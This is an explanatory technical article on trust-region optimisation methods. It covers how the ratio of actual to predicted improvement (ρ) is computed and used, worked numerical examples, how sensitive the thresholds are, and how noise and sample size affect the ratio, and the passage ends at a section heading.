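# Comparing the predicted and actual effects of updates to detect failing local models

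## What is a local model, and what does it predict about an update?

In mathematical optimisation, a procedure repeatedly changes a set of adjustable numbers to improve a score. Fitting a curve to data and training a neural network are both examples. Computing the score for every possible setting of the numbers would take far too long, so many procedures choose each change using a local model, a simplified approximation of the score that is accurate near the current setting. The local model also predicts how much the change will improve the score, and measuring the score again afterwards shows whether the prediction was right.

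Trust-region methods are a family of algorithms that compare the predicted and actual effects of every step, and use the comparison to decide whether to keep the change and how far the next one may go. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (Rieussec and Bastin, 2026) traces them to the work of Levenberg and Marquardt. The idea also applies well outside these methods. For example, people who predict what an update will do to an AI system can check the prediction after making the update, and a large miss might be a sign that the update did something they had not foreseen. How informative that sign is depends on what caused the miss.

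### Objective, gradient and curvature

The score is the objective, the adjustable numbers are the parameters, and an update is any change to the parameters. Engineers try to raise some objectives, such as the points a game-playing program wins, and lower others. When they train a neural network, they usually minimise a cost. *Taylor Approximations*, a set of university course notes by Grosse, defines the cost as the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that measures how bad the network's answer to an example was. The parameters in this case are the network's weights, often millions or billions of them.

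The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the objective changes when that parameter moves a little and the others stay fixed. Curvature is the rate at which the slopes change as the parameters move. Both describe the objective near the current parameters, so neither reveals an abrupt change farther away.

The Hessian is the full table of curvatures, with a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, so in practice people approximate it.

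### Taylor models, near and far

The first-order Taylor model extends the current slope in a straight line. Write f for the objective, x for the current parameters, s for the step and g for the gradient:

m(s) = f(x) + g·s

The product g·s multiplies each slope by the distance moved in that parameter and adds up the results. The second-order model also bends the line, using the Hessian H:

m(s) = f(x) + g·s + ½ s·Hs

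Both models match the objective's value and slope at s = 0, but become less accurate as the step grows. Nocedal and Wright, in the textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods*, give an error of the order of the step length squared when the curvature term is approximate, and cubed when it is exact. Halving a short step therefore cuts the error to roughly a quarter in the first case and an eighth in the second.

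For example, suppose we want to minimize the one-parameter objective f(w) = 10 − 6w + w² + w³, starting at w = 0. The value there is 10, the slope is −6 and the second derivative is 2. For a step s, the first-order model is therefore 10 − 6s and the second-order model is 10 − 6s + s². Both omit the cubic term, which is negligible when s is close to 0 but dominates when s is large.

| Step s | True objective | First-order model | Second-order model |
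|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.411 | 9.4 | 9.41 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 28 | −8 | 1 |

At a step of 0.1, both local models are nearly perfect. The second-order model reaches its minimum of 1 at a step of 3, so an optimiser that relied on it without limit would take that step and land at 28, almost three times the starting value. The first-order model has no minimum, and some second-order models also lack one. The NEOS Guide's *Trust-Region Methods* points out that a quadratic that curves downwards in some direction falls without limit, so it must be a poor guide to large steps. The usual remedy is to restrict the step to a trust region, the set of updates close enough to the current point for the local model to be relied on. The size of that region is its radius.

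The distance the weights can move before a Taylor model becomes inaccurate varies from problem to problem. Grosse notes that neural networks can often learn interesting functions without their weights moving far, in which case a Taylor model can stay useful for much of training. But he also describes weights moving away from a saddle point (a flat spot from which the cost falls in some directions and rises in others) until the approximation is no longer accurate.

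### Predicted and realised improvement

The predicted improvement is the gain that the local model assigns to a proposed update. The realised improvement is the gain measured after making or trying the update. The order of subtraction depends on the direction of the task, so that a positive number always means "better":

- When minimising, predicted improvement = m(0) − m(s), and realised improvement = f(x) − f(x + s).
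- When maximising, predicted improvement = m(s) − m(0), and realised improvement = f(x + s) − f(x).

There are two ways to compare an update's realised improvement with its predicted improvement. The gap is the realised improvement minus the predicted improvement. The actual-to-predicted ratio, written ρ (rho) in the optimisation literature, is the realised improvement divided by the predicted improvement.

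For the second-order model in the table, a step of 0.1 gives a predicted improvement of 0.59 and an actual improvement of 0.589, so the gap is −0.001 and ρ is 0.998. At a step of 1, the gap is −1 and ρ is 0.8. At a step of 2, the model predicts an improvement of 8, but the objective doesn't change, so ρ is 0. At a step of 3, the model predicts an improvement of 9, but the objective worsens by 18, so ρ is −2.

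When the optimiser chooses the step, a negative ρ means that the step did harm, because the predicted improvement cannot be negative. As Nocedal and Wright explain, the optimiser picks the best step on the local model from a region that includes staying put, so the model never predicts that the chosen step will be worse than no step. The predicted improvement can be negative when the update comes from somewhere else. If the local model predicts that such an update will do harm, and it does exactly that much harm, ρ is 1, so ρ needs to be read alongside the sign of the prediction.

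A ρ well above 1 is also a misprediction, because the objective fell much more than the local model predicted. *Trust-Region Methods* (Chen, 2025), a set of lecture notes, treats any large positive ρ as good agreement between the local model and the objective. That rule is sensible if the only goal is to keep descending, but it is too generous for checking whether the local model was right.

Each value of ρ tests the local model along only one step. The same local model has a ρ of 0.998 at a step of 0.1 and a ρ of −2 at a step of 3.

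### Why a difference and a ratio answer different questions

The gap measures how much was lost or gained against the forecast, in the units of the objective. The ratio ρ has no units and measures what fraction of the predicted gain was realised. An update with a predicted gain of 100 and a realised gain of 90 has a gap of −10 and a ρ of 0.9. Another, with a predicted gain of 1 and a realised loss of 1, has a gap of only −2 but a ρ of −1. The first update has the larger shortfall, but only the second has a negative ρ, which shows that the local model got the direction of the change wrong.

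Forecasters also face this choice. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) cites a re-examination of a forecasting competition with 1,001 data series. Under one common error measure, the rankings depended on the scale of each series, so 5 series dominated them and the other 996 had little effect. Unit-free measures avoid this problem, which is a reason to use ρ when comparing updates of very different sizes.

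But ρ is unstable when the prediction is close to zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows that ratio-based measures become enormous when the denominator is close to zero and undefined when it is zero, and that this happens with ordinary data. It adds that relative errors, which divide a forecast's error by the error of a benchmark forecast, have an undefined mean and infinite variance. An average of ρ over many updates carries a similar risk, since a few tiny predictions could dominate it.

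Suppose each measurement of the objective in the table may be off by up to 0.005, so the difference between two of them may be off by up to 0.01. At a step of 1, the second-order ρ still lies between 0.798 and 0.802. At a step of 0.001, the predicted improvement is only about 0.006, so the same error can put ρ anywhere from −0.67 to 2.67, even though the local model is almost perfect at that distance. Over that whole range of ρ, the gap stays within 0.01 of zero.

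Sun and Nocedal (2022), in *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions*, warn of "wild oscillations" in ρ, which arise because the predicted improvement shrinks with the radius but the noise does not. They add the same constant, a multiple of the largest possible measurement error, to the top and bottom of the ratio. With their typical settings, the constant would be 0.02 in the example, and the range would narrow to between 0.62 and 1.38. However, ρ may now be near 1 only because the step was too small to test anything. The *Trust-Region Dynamics* page for the optimisation software Retro describes a different convention, which sets ρ to 0 whenever the predicted improvement is almost zero, so the same uninformative step would count as a success under the first rule and a failure under the second.

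### Policies, returns and advantages

Much of the later evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Readers need four more terms to follow this evidence, and the example of a commuter can illustrate them all.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Our commuter's policy on dry days is to cycle half the time and take the bus the other half. A policy's return is its average total reward per episode. Let an episode be one day, and the reward be minus the minutes spent travelling. If a day by bike takes 70 minutes and a day by bus takes 80, the return on dry days is −75. Many methods also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less.

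The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. Cycling has an advantage of +5 and the bus −5. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the advantage as the benefit of taking the action once and then returning to the policy, relative to following the policy all along. The advantage therefore includes later consequences. Someone who cycles in must also get the bike home, and the 70 minutes include the ride back.

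KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, multiply each action's probability under the old policy by the natural logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, then add up the results. If the commuter goes from cycling 50% of the time to 60%, the divergence is about 0.02. Going from 50% to 90%, a shift four times as large, gives 0.51, which is about 25 times as much. The divergence also depends on the order of the policies. Measured from the new policy to the old, the move to 90% gives 0.37. Reinforcement-learning methods use KL divergence to limit how much an update changes behaviour, much as a radius limits a step. They need this limit because their local model of reward, known as a surrogate, is based on data gathered before the update.

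### Three ways a prediction can fail

Suppose the commuter, relying on a log of past journeys, decides to cycle 90% of the time. From the log, the commuter predicts an average of 71 minutes a day instead of 75, a gain of 4 minutes.

One possibility is that the step went beyond the range where the local model is accurate. The log covers a period of cycling every other day, and near-daily cycling brings tired legs and 78-minute days. The average rises to 78.2, and ρ is −0.8. A move to 60% might have gone just as predicted, so the remedy in this case is a shorter step. Rieussec and Bastin take an overly long step to be the typical cause of a low ρ. This is reasonable in their setting because they assume that the local model exactly matches the objective's value and slope at the current point. Under that assumption, the prediction will hold for a short enough step, as long as the slope is not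 zero and the measurements are exact.

The assumption can fail, and then the local model is wrong even nearby. Suppose the log covers a few days with a lucky tailwind, and cycling really takes 85 minutes. Moving to 90% has a predicted gain of 4 minutes but actually loses 2. Moving to 60% has a predicted gain of 1 minute but actually loses half a minute. In both cases ρ is −0.5, and making the change smaller still will not bring it to 1. More generally, as the step shrinks, ρ tends towards the true slope along the step divided by the slope in the local model, so it approaches 1 only if the local model has the slope right.

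Such errors are common where nobody can compute the gradient directly. *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees* (Chaudhry, Scheinberg and Sun, 2026) studies methods that build the local model by fitting a simple formula through sampled values of the objective. If the samples lie almost in a line, they give little information about the slope across that line. A low ρ alone is not enough to decide whether to shrink the radius or improve the local model, so the paper's algorithm also checks whether the model is "fully linear", meaning that within a given radius its slope is wrong by at most a constant times the radius, and its values by at most a constant times the radius squared. After a low ρ, the algorithm shrinks the radius only if the model passes this test. Otherwise it rejects the step, keeps the radius the same and improves the model, for instance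 with a better-placed sample.

Calculating the curvature exactly doesn't guarantee a good local model either. Grosse gives the example of networks built from ReLUs, units whose output has a sharp corner. Standard software returns zero for their second derivative, and he warns that the resulting curvature "might not be a good local approximation to the cost".

The remaining possibility is that the measured quantity was not the one that mattered. Suppose the log is accurate and the commuter's legs hold up. The commuter saves exactly 4 minutes a day, so the gap is zero and ρ is 1. But the purpose of the change was to start work in better shape, and the commuter now arrives soaked in sweat and can't work properly until ten. Minutes were a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the commuter wanted, and both the prediction and the measurement were about the proxy. Neither a shorter step nor a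 better local model of travel time would have revealed the problem.

Grosse explains that the goal of training a neural network is a low average loss over all the data it might be given, but training minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples. He notes that progress in some directions may even be harmful because it amounts to overfitting, in which the network learns quirks of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Such an update can lower the training loss by exactly the predicted amount while making the network perform worse on new data.

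## How do trust-region methods use the ratio of actual to predicted improvement?

On each iteration, a trust-region method builds a local model, uses it to choose a step, tries the step, and computes ρ, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement, to decide what to do next.

### The algorithm step by step

The version in Nocedal and Wright's *Trust-Region Methods* minimises an objective f. It starts from a point x with a radius Δ (delta) and repeats six steps:

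1. Build the local model. Compute the gradient g at x and a table of curvatures B, which may be the exact Hessian H or an approximation to it, and form the second-order model m(s) with B in place of H.
2. Choose a step. Among all steps no longer than Δ, find the s that makes m(s) lowest.
3. Measure the objective at x + s.
4. Divide the realised improvement by the predicted improvement to get ρ.
5. Accept or reject. If ρ is above a threshold η (eta), which is at least zero and less than ¼, move to x + s. Otherwise stay at x.
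6. Resize. If ρ is below ¼, cut the radius to a quarter. If ρ is above ¾ and the step went right to the edge of the trust region, double the radius, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise leave it alone.

The radius grows only if the step reached the edge of the trust region, because a step that stops short of the edge was not limited by the radius, and a larger radius would not have changed it.

Steps 5 and 6 have separate thresholds, so an optimiser can keep a step and still shrink the radius. For example, if η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, the optimiser keeps the step because ρ exceeds η. But the objective improved by only a fifth of the predicted amount, so the optimiser shrinks the radius to limit the next step.

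Rejecting a step takes little extra computation, because the optimiser returns to x, where it already has the gradient and the curvatures. It only has to repeat step 2 with a smaller radius and measure f once more. With several parameters, the new step usually points in a different direction as well as being shorter. Curvature matters less over short distances, so as the radius shrinks the step turns towards steepest descent, the direction in which the objective falls fastest.

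Step 2 can be hard to solve exactly, but Nocedal and Wright show that the method still converges with approximate solutions if each step achieves some fixed fraction of the predicted improvement at the Cauchy point. The Cauchy point is the lowest point of the local model along the steepest-descent line within the trust region.

### A worked example

Suppose a trust-region method is minimizing f(x) = √(1 + x²), which has its minimum value of 1 at x = 0, and starts at x = 2 with a radius of 10. At x = 2, the objective is 2.24, its slope is 0.894 and its second derivative is only 0.089. Because the curve is almost straight there, the second-order local model is a wide parabola whose lowest point is 10 units away, at x = −8. The step to the model's lowest point, called a Newton step, just fits inside the radius.

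The local model predicts that f will fall by 4.47, to −2.24, even though f never goes below 1. The step actually raises f by 5.83, so the optimiser rejects it, cuts the radius to 2.5 and tries again.

| Start | Radius | Trial point | Predicted improvement | Realised improvement | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | −8 | 4.47 | −5.83 | −1.30 | Reject, cut radius to 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.96 | 1.12 | 0.57 | Accept, keep radius |
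| −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.79 | Accept, keep radius |
| 0.125 | 2.5 | −0.002 | 0.00787 | 0.00778 | 0.99 | Accept, keep radius |

In the last two rows ρ is above ¾, but the radius stays the same because the steps are much shorter than 2.5.

Without the check, Newton's method would have diverged. For this objective, a Newton step always takes x to −x³, so from 2 the optimiser would go to −8, then to 512, and so on. From any starting point between −1 and 1, the same formula converges to the minimum very quickly. The optimiser needed only one rejection to get into that interval, and after that the radius never limited its steps again.

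### How much do the thresholds matter?

The thresholds of ¼ and ¾ are conventions. In *Sensitivity of trust-region algorithms to their parameters*, Gould, Orban and colleagues (2004) tested how much such choices affect performance. Their version of the algorithm uses one threshold to decide when to reject a step and shrink the trust region, and another to decide when to enlarge the region. They tried each of 3,960 combinations of the two thresholds and the two resizing factors on 24 standard test problems, most with about 1,000 parameters.

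| Setting | Reject and shrink if ρ is below | Enlarge if ρ is at least | Shrink factor | Growth factor | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 to 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 14.75 |
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 20.6 |
| Worst | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 47 |

The best setting needed 28% fewer iterations than the standard one, and the worst needed more than twice as many. But every run reached its target within 1,000 iterations, so on these problems the thresholds affected only how long the optimiser took. A shrink factor can slow the optimiser by causing extra rejections. If the optimiser in the worked example had halved the radius after the first rejection, it would have tried a step of 5, landed at −3 with a ρ of −0.28, and had to reject that step too.

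Some of the 28% is probably luck, because the best setting was chosen from thousands tested on the same 24 problems. Raising the growth threshold from 0.99 to 0.995, with everything else fixed, increased the number of iterations by about 12%, and it is hard to see why such a small change should matter that much. Gould and colleagues warn that their results depend on the test set, but they suggest thresholds of 0.0001 and 0.99, with factors of 0.25 and 3.5.

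These settings accept almost any step that lowers the objective, even if the local model predicted the decrease badly. The NEOS Guide's *Trust-Region Methods* also gives 0.0001 as a typical acceptance threshold, so a step that achieves a thousandth of its predicted improvement is accepted. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the objective improved, but very weak evidence that the local model was right. Using ρ to detect a failing local model requires checking its value against a much stricter threshold than optimisers use.

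### From damping to trust regions

People were limiting the length of steps long before anyone used the term "trust region". *Recent advances in trust region algorithms* (Yuan, 2015) traces the idea to Levenberg, who was fitting curves to data in 1944. The usual method for this could produce enormous steps when the equations for the step were close to having no unique solution, so Levenberg added a damping term that kept the steps short. Morrison (in 1960) and Marquardt (in 1963) each rediscovered the method, but few people noticed Morrison's work, which was published in a conference proceedings.

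Powell was among the first to turn this into a general approach to optimisation, with an algorithm published in 1970. Fletcher called it the "restricted step" method, and a survey by Moré made "trust region" the standard name. Sorensen's 1982 paper applied the idea to Newton's method and proved that the resulting method converges. *A simple and practical adaptive trust-region method* (Hamad and Hinder, 2026) still treats Sorensen's version as the classical one.

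Damping and a radius are two ways of setting the same limit. A theorem by Moré and Sorensen, which Nocedal and Wright prove, states that the best step within the radius always satisfies

(B + λI)s = −g

for some damping λ (lambda) of zero or more. Here I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount of curvature in every direction. If the step stops short of the edge, λ is zero. In the second row of the worked example, λ is 0.268, which is three times the second derivative. It makes the total curvature four times as large, and so the step is a quarter as long as the Newton step. Some optimisers for neural networks adjust λ directly and have no explicit radius.

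### Why shrinking the radius eventually works

Subtracting 1 from ρ gives the gap between actual and predicted improvement, divided by the predicted improvement. Both the gap and the predicted improvement get smaller as the radius shrinks, so ρ approaches 1 only if the gap shrinks faster.

Suppose the local model has the right value and the right gradient at x. Its error within a distance Δ is then at most KΔ², where the constant K depends on how quickly the objective's slope can change and on how large the curvatures in B are. The predicted improvement shrinks more slowly. Once Δ is small it is at least ½‖g‖Δ, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, a measure of how steep the objective is at x. Yuan credits this bound to Powell. Dividing the error by the predicted improvement gives

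|ρ − 1| ≤ 2KΔ / ‖g‖

Halving the radius halves this bound. Once Δ is below ‖g‖/4K, ρ must be at least ½, and the optimiser accepts the step. From x = 2 in the worked example, ρ is −1.30 at a radius of 10, 0.57 at 2.5, 0.99 at 0.625 and 0.999 at 0.156. (It approaches 1 faster than the bound requires because the local model there has the right curvature as well.)

Convergence follows from this. As long as the gradient stays away from zero, the radius cannot fall below some fixed size, so every step with a ρ of at least ¼ lowers the objective by at least a fixed amount. If the objective is bounded below, that cannot continue forever, so the gradient must approach zero.

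Nocedal and Wright prove that the gradient tends to zero if the threshold η is positive. If η is zero, they prove only that the gradient keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero, and it might move away again in between. A tiny positive threshold gives the better guarantee with no apparent loss of performance, since Gould and colleagues could not distinguish the performance of any threshold between 0 and 0.0001.

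### What convergence does not guarantee

A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, may be a saddle point rather than a minimum. Using the exact Hessian and solving step 2 almost exactly rules out saddle points from which the objective curves downwards in some direction. But if the objective has several minima, the optimiser may still settle in a poor one, even with ρ close to 1 at every step. Hamad and Hinder note that finding the global minimum is intractable when there are many parameters.

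An objective may have no stationary point for the method to converge to. The gradient of e⁻ˣ approaches zero only as x goes to infinity, and Hamad and Hinder point out that something similar can happen with cross-entropy, a loss commonly used to train classifiers. Their method's guarantee covers this case because it says that either the smallest gradient found so far tends to zero or the objective decreases without limit.

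Convergence proofs of this kind also put no limit on how long the optimiser will take.

### When the standard rule is slow

Mathematicians compare the speeds of methods by how many iterations each might need to bring the length of the gradient below a tolerance ε. Cartis, Gould and Toint constructed objectives on which classical trust-region methods need a number of iterations proportional to ε⁻². This is as bad as the worst case for gradient descent, which doesn't use curvature. The best possible guarantee for methods that use curvature is proportional to ε^(−3/2). Making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies ε⁻² by 100 and ε^(−3/2) by about 32.

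Hamad and Hinder (2022), in *A consistently adaptive trust-region method*, therefore call the standard ratio rule "provably bad". They replace ρ with a modified ratio:

ρ̂ = [f(x) − f(x + s)] / [m(0) − m(s) + (θ/2)·‖∇f(x + s)‖·‖s‖]

The new term multiplies the length of the step, ‖s‖, by the steepness of the objective at the trial point, ‖∇f(x + s)‖, and by θ/2, where θ is a small constant set to 0.1. A long step that ends somewhere steep now has to lower the objective by more to count as a success.

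I think of the term as adding a second measurement. The ordinary ρ compares only two heights.

When a step ends at the lowest point of the local model, the model's slope there is zero, so any slope in the real objective there is an error that ρ does not measure. The change makes little difference in the worked example, where 0.57 becomes 0.56 and 0.79 becomes 0.77. It matters more when the predicted improvement is tiny and the real objective is steep at the trial point.

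With the modified ratio, the method achieves the ε^(−3/2) guarantee. Its worst-case iteration bound is also less sensitive to how fast the objective's curvature can change. If the curvature can change 100 times as fast, the bound rises tenfold, compared with a thousandfold for TRACE, an earlier trust-region method with the same dependence on ε.

These are worst cases, and ordinary problems seem to be easier. In their 2026 paper, Hamad and Hinder tested an improved version of their method on 125 standard problems with at least 100 parameters. Its geometric mean time was 8.9 seconds, against 18.0 for an established trust-region program. But when they put the ordinary ρ back in, performance barely changed. Most of the gain over their earlier version came from a better way of solving step 2. The objection is a good reason to prefer the modified ratio when someone needs a guarantee, but little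 reason to worry about ρ in everyday use.

Another modification, described by Yuan, is the "retrospective" method of Bastin and colleagues. It waits until the optimiser has accepted a step and built the next local model at the new point, then divides the measured improvement by the improvement that the new model gives for the same step. The argument for this is that the new model should be tested because the radius will limit a step chosen with it. After the second row of the worked example, the retrospective ratio is 1.00, although ρ was only 0.57, so this method would allow a larger radius where the classical one leaves it unchanged.

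### When to rebuild the local model instead

The argument for shrinking the radius relies on the local model having the right gradient. People use derivative-free methods when the objective comes from a source such as a slow simulation or a physical experiment. These methods estimate the gradient from samples, so it may be wrong. After a low ρ, they therefore usually check the samples before shrinking the radius.

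*A Derivative-Free Gauss-Newton Method* (Cartis and Roberts, 2017) also keeps a lower bound on the radius while the algorithm repairs the samples. Otherwise, a run of failures caused by bad samples could make the steps needlessly small.

Rebuilding the local model from new samples after each failure would be safe but slow. With 100 parameters, a first-order model needs 101 samples and a full second-order model needs 5,151, and each sample might require a long simulation. Powell's derivative-free methods instead measure only one or two new points per iteration, chosen partly to improve the objective and partly to keep the samples well spread.

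Chaudhry and colleagues prove that methods close to Powell's converge at a competitive rate. An important part of the proof is that a step must succeed if the local model is accurate enough for its radius and the radius is small compared with the true gradient, but not so small that measurement error swamps the result. So when a step fails and the local model has passed its accuracy test, the radius was too large. Their algorithm also counts a step as successful only if the estimated gradient is large enough compared with the radius. This is because the radius controls the accuracy of the gradient estimate as well as the length of the step, and an estimate smaller than its own possible error is unreliable.

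It is less clear how often repairs are needed in practice. In *On the Geometry Phase in Model-Based Algorithms for Derivative-Free Optimization* (2008), Fasano, Morales and Nocedal used smooth problems with 2 to 15 parameters to test an algorithm that does not control where its samples lie. Scheinberg and Toint call the results "surprisingly good" in *Self-correcting geometry in model-based algorithms for derivative-free unconstrained optimization* (2009). They suggest this is because a rejected step still yields a measurement, and adding it to the samples can improve the next local model. Their own algorithm relies on this effect and makes special repairs only near the end, when the estimated gradient is close to zero and the algorithm has to check whether the true gradient is too. They also show that convergence is no longer guaranteed if the repairs are dropped altogether.

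### Directions not taken and quantities not measured

The counterexample that Scheinberg and Toint use to show this is also a warning about ρ. The objective has two parameters:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + α(x₂² + (10 − x₁)x₂) when x₁ is below 10, and x₁² + αx₂² otherwise

where α is a positive constant. The optimiser starts at (10, 0) with a radius of 2 and six well-spread samples, which fit the local model x₁² + αx₂² exactly. It moves to (8, 0). The predicted improvement is 36 and so is the realised improvement, so ρ is 1.

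After each successful step, the algorithm replaces its most distant sample with the newest point. The next four steps go to 6, 4, 2 and 0 along the same line and improve the objective by 28, 20, 12 and 4, exactly as predicted. By then every sample lies on the line x₂ = 0, so the local model contains no information about how the objective changes away from that line. The optimiser stops at (0, 0), where the local model is flat but the true slope in the x₂ direction is 10α. If α is 1, moving x₂ to −5 would lower the objective from 0 to −25.

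The optimiser stopped in the wrong place even though ρ, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement, was exactly 1 on five consecutive steps. This happened partly because every step was accepted, so no rejected point supplied the missing information.

An optimiser that can compute the exact gradient would not have stopped there, since the gradient describes the function in every direction. However, it does so only close to the current point. In the worked example, the local model built at −0.5 gives exactly the right value 2.5 units to the right, at x = 2, but at the same distance to the left it gives 4.47 when the true value is 3.16. That example has one parameter, so there are only two directions to check, whereas a network with a million parameters has a million independent directions, and each ρ tests the model along only one line.

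ρ also gives no information about quantities outside the objective. In the worked example, f has the same value at −0.5 as at 0.5, so measuring f cannot show which side of zero the optimiser is on. If x were the angle of a ship's rudder and f were the drag, the accepted step from 2 to −0.5 would have turned the ship the other way, and ρ would still be 0.57. To detect that, someone would have to predict and measure the ship's heading as well.

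## How can a failing local model be told from noise?

In most of the examples so far, the optimiser could measure the objective exactly. In practice, people often estimate it from a limited number of trials, so ρ can be far from 1 by chance alone. Before attributing a large gap to the local model, they need to know how large a gap chance could produce.

### How many trials does one comparison need?

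Suppose a local model predicts that an update will raise a program's success rate by 0.02, from 0.50 to 0.52. To measure the realised improvement, someone runs the old and new versions on n tasks each and subtracts one success rate from the other. Each outcome is 1 or 0, and at rates near one half its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 0.5. Its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 0.25. Averaging n outcomes divides the variance by n, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its error) is

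√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

For a standard error of 0.01, n has to be 5,000 for each version.

Pairing the trials means far fewer are needed. Both versions attempt the same tasks, with the same random numbers wherever the test uses any, a technique called common random numbers. If the two outcomes on a task have a correlation of c, the variance of their difference is 0.5(1 − c). With a correlation of 0.8 that is 0.1, so n = 0.1/0.01² = 1,000. In this example, a correlation of 0.8 means that the two versions get different results on about 10% of the tasks, and the other 90% add no noise to the difference. The new version might succeed on 6% where the old one failed, and fail on 4% where the old one succeeded.

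A standard error of 0.01 is still large for judging the local model. Dividing it by the predicted improvement of 0.02 gives ρ a standard error of 0.5. Even if the prediction were perfect, about 7% of measured ratios would fall below ¼, the usual threshold for shrinking the radius. Reducing the standard error of ρ to 0.1 would take 25 times as many paired tasks, or 25,000.

Ha, Shashaani and Pasupathy (2024) point out in *Complexity of Zeroth- and First-order Stochastic Trust-Region Algorithms* that pairing in machine learning often means computing the loss on the same data points with the old and new parameters. They add that pairing is impossible when runs cannot be repeated exactly, as in some quantum computing. Pairing helps less on long tasks, because a small early difference can lead the two versions into different situations, where the shared random numbers no longer affect the same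 events.

### Trust-region methods with noisy measurements

An optimiser that takes thousands of steps can rarely run 25,000 trials for each, so it has to work with unreliable values of ρ. One way to handle this is Sun and Nocedal's relaxed ratio, which adds the same constant to the numerator and denominator of ρ. The theory assumes that no measurement of the objective is off by more than a known amount ε_f, and no gradient by more than ε_g. Under these assumptions, the optimiser keeps returning to points where the gradient is small, and after its first visit the objective stays within a fixed distance of its values at such points.

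The smallest gradient the optimiser can reach depends on ε_g and on the square root of ε_f. The square root arises because, near a minimum with curvature M, a gradient of length ‖g‖ means the function can fall by only about ‖g‖²/2M more. The optimiser cannot distinguish a fall smaller than ε_f from noise. Measurements 100 times as accurate therefore make the final gradient only 10 times smaller.

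With Sun and Nocedal's typical settings, the relaxed ratio can let the optimiser accept a step even if the measured objective worsens by up to 3.6 times ε_f. This leniency is sensible when the aim is to keep taking steps, and one reinforcement-learning method similarly adds a standard deviation to ρ. But leniency makes acceptance even weaker evidence that the local model was right.

Sun and Nocedal tested both ratios on a quadratic objective with eight parameters. The ordinary ρ varied so much that the radius collapsed and the optimiser almost stopped, while the relaxed version kept making progress. But in many other tests the shrinking radius was useful, because smaller steps made the gradient fluctuate less.

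Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, prove a similar guarantee for the ordinary ratio under bounded errors, and find that relaxing the test brings no noticeable theoretical advantage. Both guarantees are loose, so this finding is compatible with the experiment. In the eight-parameter example, the gradient's length was 0.02 at the start. With the example's numbers, Sun and Nocedal's formula gives a guaranteed length of only about 0.25, and the formula for the ordinary ratio cannot give less than 0.12. Neither guarantee implies any progress from that starting point, so the experiment is the better evidence for relaxing the ratio.

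Random trials can also produce an occasional error far larger than any fixed bound. Chen, Menickelly and Scheinberg (2015), in *Stochastic Optimization Using a Trust-Region Method and Random Models*, allow for this by assuming that at each step, whatever happened before, the local model is fully linear with probability at least α. They also assume that both measurements used in ρ are within a constant times Δ² of the truth with probability at least β. The rest of the time, the local model and the measurements can be wrong by any amount. If α and β are high enough, the gradient tends to zero with probability 1.

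In the worked example, it is enough for both probabilities to be about 0.953, so the method can tolerate roughly one worthless local model in 21 and one worthless pair of measurements in 21. The experiments suggest that it tolerates even more errors.

Some accepted steps will be what Chen and colleagues call "false successful" steps, where the measured objective improves but the true objective hardly improves or gets worse. The optimiser cannot identify these steps, but it still converges because the radius limits the damage from each one and the real improvements outweigh that damage on average. The proof concerns long-run behaviour and does not guarantee that any particular ρ is right.

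*Stochastic Adaptive Optimization with Unreliable Inputs* (2025) adds a bound on the number of steps that holds with high probability. In its trust-region analysis, an accepted step with a large enough radius improves the objective by an amount proportional to the radius squared, minus an allowance for the errors in the two measurements.

### What accuracy costs as the steps shrink

Near the end of an optimisation, the gradient shrinks along with the radius Δ. The predicted improvement is roughly proportional to their product, so measurement errors have to shrink in proportion to Δ². With n independent trials, the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so the number of trials has to grow in proportion to Δ⁻⁴. Halving the radius therefore requires 16 times as many trials.

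How much pairing saves depends on how the outcomes respond to a small step. A success-or-failure outcome either flips or stays the same. If a step half as long flips half as many outcomes, the variance of the difference is proportional to Δ. If each outcome instead changes smoothly, by an amount proportional to the step, the variance is proportional to Δ². Ha and colleagues work out what this means for optimisers that estimate the gradient from measurements of the objective:

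| Type of trial | Trials needed per measurement | Effect of halving the radius | Total trials to reach a gradient of length ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Δ⁻⁴ | 16 times as many | ε⁻⁶ |
| Paired, outcomes can jump | Δ⁻³ | 8 times as many | ε⁻⁵ |
| Paired, outcomes change smoothly | Δ⁻² | 4 times as many | ε⁻⁴ |

(These are rates of growth, and they leave out constants and slowly growing factors.)

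If the optimiser can also compute a gradient for each trial, and that gradient changes smoothly too, the total falls to about ε⁻², close to the best possible without noise. *Stochastic Trust-Region Methods for Over-parameterized Models* (2026) proves that the number of steps has a bound of order ε⁻² log(1/ε) in another favourable case, where the system being trained has more parameters than it needs to fit its data.

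For larger problems, Dzahini, Shashaani and Cartis prove in *Sample complexity and scalability of adaptive-sampling trust-region methods* (November 2026) that methods building each local model in a few randomly chosen directions need a total of order ε⁻⁴ trials, up to a logarithmic factor. They analyse two ways of computing ρ: running new trials at the old and new points, or reusing the trials that built the local model. Reuse requires fewer trials, but the optimiser chose the step because it looked good on exactly those trials. Earlier proofs could not handle this because they treated the new point as fixed before the trials took place. Dzahini and colleagues bound the error at every point in the trust region at once, so their proof holds however the optimiser chose the step.

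### The optimiser's curse

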